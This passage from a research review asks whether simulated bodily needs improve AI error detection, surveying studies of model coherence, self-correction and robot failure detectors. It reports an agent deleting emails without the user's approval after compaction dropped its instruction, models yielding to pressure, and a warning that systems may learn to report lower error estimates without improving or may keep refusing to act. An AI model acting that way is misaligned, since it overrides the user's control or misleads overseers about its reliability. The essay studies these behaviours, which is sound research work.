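Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a subtler version of the rain example. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. Some sources are careful and others careless. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct values are

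P(closure) = (0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) ≈ 0.307,

where 0.258 is the chance that the newspaper is careful and 0.742 the chance that it is careless. A model's own answers should fit together in the same way, even if they are wrong.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. Their direct estimates differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, which were 0.08 and 0.12 for these two models and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In all seven models, probabilities that only had to add up to 1 typically did so to within 0.02, so a mismatch like 0.7 and 0.5 would be unusual.

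Some of the gaps arose because answers changed with the wording of the question, which Potash identified by asking some questions in three ways. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's was mostly random variation, which averaging several answers would reduce, but much of Gemini's persisted however Potash worded the question. Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent.

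Larger gaps also predicted larger errors. In every model, direct answers with a large gap were further from the truth than those with a small one, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.8. This is partly inevitable, since two conflicting estimates can't both be right. Even so, a system with no body and no access to the correct answers can use incoherence as an error signal. But incoherence doesn't indicate which estimate to keep. The implied value was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

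Potash's software, not the models, made these comparisons. But an agent that saved its earlier answers and could run a short program could do the same calculation.

### Missing a mistake in one's own text

A model can have a mistake in plain view and still pass over it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and let the model continue. He then calculated

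blind spot = 1 − (success rate after an error in its own answer / success rate after an error in the user's message),

where success means reaching the right final answer.

In 14 models without special training for long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to reject the error, since they did so when it appeared to come from the user. When the error was in their own answer, it conflicted with what they would otherwise have said, but they didn't act on the conflict.

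The simplest remedy was to add the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training also worked. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. On school maths problems, it then succeeded 55.6% of the time after a user's error and 36.3% after its own, for a blind spot of

1 − 36.3/55.6 ≈ 0.35,

down from 0.97. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data: the typical example in several standard datasets contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "But", while the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170.

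This is good evidence that training can teach the habit without any bodily stake in the result. But the models could often recognise the inserted errors, like the planted answers that Gemma easily rejected. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, so the blind spot probably accounts for a modest share of ordinary mistakes.

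Other studies have found models partial to their own work. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to keep its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that eight models, taken together, ranked their own medical conversations higher than outside judges did, although Claude Opus scored its own more harshly. But in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models that could see the reasoning behind an answer judged their own answers much as they judged those of other models.

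### Losing an earlier commitment

A language model cannot check two conflicting statements against each other once one of them has disappeared from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a long task nearly fills the window, the software often replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest emails to delete. The user told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. When the user then sent a message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction, so the agent had no record of the promise it was breaking.

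When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. This supports part of the embodied argument, since having a commitment in context doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. But the same agent, with no body, had followed the instruction in every session before compaction. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, which gave the agent a reason to delete emails.

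In a wider set of tests, the summaries preserved an average of only 17% of such instructions. Wang and colleagues prevented most of the drift by attaching a separate list of the instructions to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of them, and models chose the compliant action in 93% to 96% of test questions.

Results can be better in practice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions containing 269 user instructions and found that the summaries kept about 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover the requirements from files it has already written, but those files seldom show what the user told it not to touch. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that an agent can't detect a summary's errors from the summary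 alone.

Better records prevent only some failures. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026) gave an agent a lasting, organised record of its task's requirements and the evidence it had gathered. Its average success rate rose from 44.5% to 50.2%, so it still failed about half the time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 attempts at long tasks and found that poor planning and forgetting both became main causes of failure as tasks grew longer.

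Guessing games isolate the role of memory. A model may agree to think of a secret object and answer questions about it, but unless something records a choice, its answers may have no choice to agree with. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses such a game to distinguish a model that contradicts its earlier answers from one whose hidden choice shifts. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers wrote a secret choice into text that two models could see but the other player could not. Both models recovered it in all 160 cases, and the drift in their choices almost disappeared. A person playing the game also needs to remember the object, and a heartbeat would not help them do so.

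### People who defend choices they did not make

If having a persistent body made people keep track of their commitments and care about conflicts between them, people should notice when someone reverses a choice they have just made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with 120 people in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. The experimenter showed each participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over that photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs each participant saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

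Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had more time to choose, but not when the faces differed more. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness".

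The participants' healthy bodies did not prevent the incoherence. A lack of time does not fully explain it either, since people with unlimited time still missed most of the swaps. Very little depended on the choice, and higher stakes or strong opinions may help people notice a reversal. When researchers reversed people's answers about moral and political issues, though, people still noticed only between a third and a half of the reversals.

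In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to people and language models. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot responses, and on some trials the next page displayed the rejected response as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. Wu also asked 15 models to choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

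The models had an advantage because their original answers were still in the conversation, while the people could no longer see theirs. Wu concludes that the models were matching text rather than monitoring themselves. In one test, he reduced the first answer to a label without reasons, and four models accepted significantly more false claims. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still caught nearly all the false claims. Noticing a contradiction requires matching a new claim against an earlier statement, whether or not that counts as self-monitoring.

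Detecting the conflict did not make the models keep their choices. When Wu described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, 13 models did so in a median of 91% of cases. A body might make a system more likely to resist such pressure, but the people in these experiments seldom noticed a conflict in the first place. They could probably have caught most of the swaps by checking a note of what they had chosen.

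## What simulated bodily needs and robot bodies add to error detection

Engineers can test whether bodily signals help a system notice its mistakes by building two copies of a machine that differ only in the signal, which neurologists can't do with patients. Researchers have built networks with simulated needs, networks that predict their own activity, and robots that model their own bodies. But most of their studies measured how well the machine did its task, not whether it noticed its errors.

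### A reward that depends on the battery

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, which is just a number. The interoceptive machine framework proposed by Candia-Rivera subtracts a cost from that number:

r = r_task − λc.

Here r_task is the reward for the task, c grows as internal variables such as battery charge leave their permitted ranges, and λ sets how much this matters. The framework leaves the exact penalty open. Suppose a robot's battery should stay between 0.2 and 0.9 of a full charge, the penalty is 100 times the squared distance outside that range, and λ is 1. At a charge of 0.15,

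c = 100 × (0.20 − 0.15)² = 0.25,

so a task that would normally earn 1 earns 0.75. At a charge of 0.10, the cost is 1 and cancels the reward completely. Candia-Rivera wants to stop success at the task from making up for internal instability, but subtraction alone can't guarantee this, since a task worth 10 would still earn 9 at that charge. His full design therefore adds hard limits that take priority over everything else.

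The internal variables can also change how randomly the robot chooses. Suppose it values one action at 1 and another at 0, and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where τ is a "temperature". It picks the higher-valued action 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 88% of the time when τ is 0.5. A designer could make the robot more cautious by lowering τ when the battery runs low. But if the robot mistakenly gives the worse action the higher value, lowering τ makes it choose that action more often.

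The part of the framework closest to error detection is an artificial "gut feeling", a forecast of threats to the system's working condition over the next few steps, with later threats counting for less. The forecast can rise before anything has gone wrong and make the system look for more information or hand over a decision. Candia-Rivera argues that people's bodily intuition helps them spot oddities that an AI system overlooks in its own output, and he hopes that the forecast could do something similar. By his definition, however, uncertainty affects the forecast only if it threatens the system's viability. A cleaning robot's doubt about whether there is a staircase ahead would count, but doubt about Adam Kalai's birthday would not unless a designer had built the robot so that making false statements threatened its viability.

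### When a confidence signal counts as interoception

Candia-Rivera's definition requires an interoceptive variable to regulate behaviour, which even an estimate of uncertainty can do. For example, a chatbot could estimate the chance that each answer is right and check the answer again if the estimate is below 70%. Its confidence would change its behaviour even though it has no body. The table compares this chatbot with his four requirements for an interoceptive system.

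| Requirement | Does the chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Track its own operating state accurately and coherently over time | Partly: it has an estimate, but starts afresh with each answer |
| Keep its internal variables within limits despite disturbances | No: it has no limits to maintain |
| Track uncertainty in a calibrated way and adjust its behaviour accordingly | Yes, if its estimates are well calibrated |
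| Change its subgoals when its internal state goes off course | No: it checks the answer and carries on with the same goal |

A programmer could add what is missing without adding a body. The chatbot could continually estimate its recent error rate, try to keep it below 10% by checking more often, and switch to easier subtasks when that failed. People who agreed about everything the program did might still disagree about whether to call this a simulated bodily need or quality control, and that disagreement would be about words. Whether the extra regulation would catch errors that the simple recheck missed is still an empirical question.

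*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a learning agent with a lasting variable of this sort, called a "trust state." A slow-acting controller maintains the trust state and uses it to suspend or resume learning, depending on how stable the agent's internal signals have been. The trust state regulates the agent but has nothing to do with a body. It determines whether the agent should learn from its experience, not whether a particular action was a mistake.

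A system that regulates its own uncertainty can also learn to lower its estimates of error without making fewer errors. Suppose a system is penalized whenever its estimated chance of error is above 30%. It can reduce a 50% estimate by checking its work, or it can learn to produce lower estimates, which takes less effort but makes them useless for detecting errors. Candia-Rivera warns that systems may exploit internal variables in this way, and that strong penalties for uncertainty could produce a system that keeps refusing to act. He recommends tying the variables to outside requirements. For error detection, the obvious requirement is that the estimates match the actual error rate, which can be checked only if someone supplies the correct answers.

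### A network that needs to read its digits

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small network on the principle that a machine should depend on the things it perceives. The network reads handwritten digits, and the digits affect its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 digits, the network goes through these steps:

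1. It reads a digit and works out what its learning rate would be if it "ingested" that digit.
2. It runs two simulations of itself on its recent examples, one at the current rate and one at the new rate.
3. It ingests the digit if the new rate gives better accuracy on those examples, and otherwise rejects it.

To make the environment change, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every 0 might count as a 9. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the network with needs. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every 100 digits, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network with needs continued to improve.

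The network adapted to the swaps because outside feedback showed which learning rate worked better. It never had to judge whether one of its answers was wrong, and its simulations relied on correctly labeled examples.

The network may also be less vulnerable to its own mistakes than Man and colleagues' description suggests. They say that misreading a digit can lead the network to mispredict the digit's effect on it. In their pseudocode, however, the effect depends on how the network reads the digit, not on the actual digit. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, its learning rate rises as it would for an 8, and only if the simulation favoured a rise. A misreading can therefore make the network miss a chance to lower its rate, but can't move the rate in a direction the simulation didn't favour.

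The comparison networks had a learning rate that was either constant or changed at random, and neither kind used simulations to choose it. A fairer control would simulate a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate and adopt whichever worked better, without needing to ingest digits. If it coped equally well with the swaps, the benefit would come from the simulations rather than from need. The researchers also didn't compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps, though they argue that methods that accumulate information from past examples work poorly in a changing environment.

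### Networks that predict their own activity

A network could also model its internal state without having to keep that state within limits. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify digits, small photographs or film reviews, and to predict some of their own activations at the same time. The training minimised

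total loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × average (predicted activation − actual activation)²,

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task.

A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. The networks became simpler on two measures of complexity, so they evidently did some of the latter. Kadambi and colleagues cite small studies of self-predicting networks as showing improved performance, but Premakumar and colleagues found only a slight gain in accuracy on the film reviews. On the other tasks, accuracy stayed about the same or fell a little, and the smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn their main task when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

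None of these measurements concerned error detection. A network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 could predict every activation that led to that mistake and still have no sign that it was wrong.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained language models to report facts about their own processing. Some questions were about "experts", the small subnetworks into which some models divide each layer. A router chooses a few experts for each token. In one Qwen model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess at the router's first choice has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Geiping reports that models could learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

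Knowing which expert processed the word "Sydney" doesn't help a model tell whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Geiping also trained models to report the entropy of their predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. Entropy is closer to a confidence signal, but it isn't independent of the answer, because both come from the same token probabilities.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can improve its calibration on questions about that behaviour. Binder and colleagues compared untrained models, models trained to predict their own behaviour and models trained to predict another model's. The average gap between the predicted probability of a behaviour and how often it occurred was 23.0 percentage points without training, 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour and 8.7 after training on the model's own. This three-way design would suit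 a test of bodily signals because it separates the effect of learning about oneself from the effect of practising the task. But the models were predicting their own behaviour, not whether their answers were true.

### Self-monitoring in a simulated animal

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) tested an agent more like an animal. It lives in a circular, one-dimensional world with five food sources and two predators that chase it. Its energy slowly falls, and food restores it. Xie added parts that estimated the agent's confidence, registered surprise, predicted its future internal states and produced a sense of how quickly time was passing.

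In the first design, the agent received these signals as extra inputs that it could ignore. They brought no significant benefit over 20 training runs. The confidence signal hardly changed, even around the agent's deaths (its standard deviation was below 0.006), and altering it had almost no effect on the agent's behavior. This may be partly because the training objective did not reward confidence for matching success.

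Xie then connected the signals directly to the agent's decisions. Low confidence made it explore more, for example, and its predictions about itself fed into its choice of action. In a harder version of the world, with poisonous food and noisy senses, the agent did better than it had with signals it could ignore, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It did not do significantly better than an agent without self-monitoring (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, p = 0.67), but 20 runs could easily be too few to detect a benefit of that size. An agent with no self-monitoring but a similar number of adjustable parameters did about as well.

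The study measured food eaten per death, so it tested survival rather than error detection. It also can't show what the energy level contributed, because every version of the agent had one and the rewards came from food and danger, not energy. The experiment does support one part of the embodied argument, that a self-monitoring signal is of little use if nothing in the system depends on it. Connecting the signal to decisions solved that problem, but agents with self-monitoring still did no better than agents without it.

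### Robots that lose a leg or drop a glass

A robot can learn a model of its own body and use it to predict the results of its movements. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) places 2006 work by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson in a tradition of robots that use such models to adapt, plan or recover from damage. Suppose the model predicts that a push of the back leg will move the robot 10 cm, but the robot moves only 6 cm. If this keeps happening, the robot can revise its model of the leg and look for a way of walking that works with the new model.

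The mismatch shows that the robot's model of its body is out of date, much like a mismatch between where a person reaching for a cup expects their hand to be and where they feel it. Detecting this error requires feedback about the body because the error concerns the body. But recovering from damage tests adaptation, and a robot could learn to walk again without getting better at recognising its mistaken movements in general.

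*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* applies the same idea to a network's own computation. The network learns to predict how its performance would change if someone altered part of its internal structure, rather than how a leg will move. So a self-model can be useful even when it doesn't describe a body.

Robot bodies can provide information that is hard to get in other ways. Geiping cites work in which robots used readings from their joints to infer unseen properties of their bodies and the ground, and could fall back on these readings when vision became unreliable. Sensing its legs helps a robot with a fogged camera walk with fewer errors, but this is different from helping it detect the errors it makes.

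Research on failure detection comes much closer to measuring whether a system can detect its own errors. Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *SAFE* (2025) and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) study how to detect when such a model is failing at its task. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from how consistent the robot's planned actions are over time and how large they are. For example, a robot that plans to reach left, then right, then left again may well be about to fail.

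ActProbe's signals come from the commands sent to the robot, not from its joints or skin, so they are closer to an efference copy than to sensation. A program without a body could produce similar signals. For example, a coding assistant that keeps reversing its own changes is also showing signs of trouble.

A vision-language model can also judge from outside whether a robot has succeeded, and *FailBench* (2026) examines how reliable such judgments are. The model receives only images, so it may miss a glass slipping slowly out of the robot's grip. A force sensor in the hand could detect the slip before it became visible. A body is most likely to improve error detection in cases like this, and researchers could measure the improvement by training two failure detectors on the same recorded attempts, one with the force readings and one without.

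Even if a detector did clearly better with the force sensor, the simple explanation would be that it had more information. A pressure pad on the table that registered the glass's weight could also reveal whether the robot had lifted the glass, though the pad would not be part of the robot's body. To show that a signal helps because it comes from a body, or because the system has to regulate it, researchers would need to compare detectors that receive the same information.

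### The missing experiment

Candia-Rivera has proposed experiments that come close to the one needed. He predicts that systems that anticipate threats to their viability will be less overconfident and better at abstaining when they should. He suggests measuring their calibration error, comparing them with ordinary uncertainty-aware models, and removing each part of his framework in turn. But he acknowledges that the framework lacks full empirical validation, and he doesn't specify that the competing systems would get the same information.

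In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) comes closest to such a comparison by training two small language models to predict the next token of a story. One had hidden units with some randomness and a "homeostatic" regulator, which penalised the model during training if the activity of those units left a target range. The other had neither. The first model's calibration error was 0.033, and the second's was 0.079.

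The random units alone could have produced this improvement, so it can't be credited to the regulator. The model with random units averages several slightly different predictions, which often reduces overconfidence. To separate the effects of the random units and the regulator, Ruffenach would need a third model with random units but no regulator. Both models also predicted poorly, choosing the right token about 16% of the time, and their test stories came from the same collection as their training stories.

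Ruffenach also let the regulated model think again, look for more context or abstain when it was uncertain. It abstained on 20 of 200 examples and got about 148 of the other 180 wrong. Abstaining therefore prevented at most 20 wrong answers, so better calibration had not made the model good at detecting its own errors.

A decisive experiment would train three copies of the same model on the same questions, with the same marks for right and wrong answers. The homeostatic copy would have an internal reserve that fell as it used computation and fell further when it got an answer wrong. It would lose reward whenever the reserve left its permitted range. The confidence copy would receive the same readings of the reserve as plain numbers and learn to predict whether its answers were right, without having to keep the readings within any range. The plain copy would have neither the readings nor the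 confidence training.

The confidence copy should have a strong confidence signal, because if the homeostatic copy beat only a weak one, the result would be little evidence about the value of simulated needs. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that confidence read from agents' internal representations was consistently better than methods based on token probabilities, on tasks involving system commands, databases and Python programs.

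The researchers would then test all three copies on unfamiliar kinds of task without telling them which answers were right. If the homeostatic copy's reserve still fell after every wrong answer, the copy could detect its errors just by reading the reserve. So during the test, the reserve would have to depend only on things that don't require an answer key, such as the amount of computation used. A low reserve might still be informative, since models often need more computation for hard questions, but the confidence copy would have the same information.

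Another control could adapt the experiment in which Łukowska and colleagues played people a recorded heartbeat. Researchers would replace the homeostatic copy's reserve with one recorded during a different set of questions. If the copy still caught as many errors, it could not have been using its current reserve to detect them.

The copies would also have to be matched for accuracy. The possible results would then have fairly clear meanings:

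| Result on unfamiliar tasks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The homeostatic copy has the highest AUROC | Having to regulate a signal helps, beyond the information in it |
| The homeostatic and confidence copies tie, and both beat the plain copy | Information and training are enough, without a need |
| All three copies have the same AUROC | Neither addition improves error detection |
| The homeostatic copy abstains more often, but its AUROC is no higher | The need makes the system more cautious, not better at recognising errors |

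Researchers would have to repeat the training many times, because two copies of a network trained identically can still differ by chance. They should include physical tasks as well as factual questions, since needing to keep its battery charged might teach a robot to recognise movements that waste energy, including many clumsy ones.
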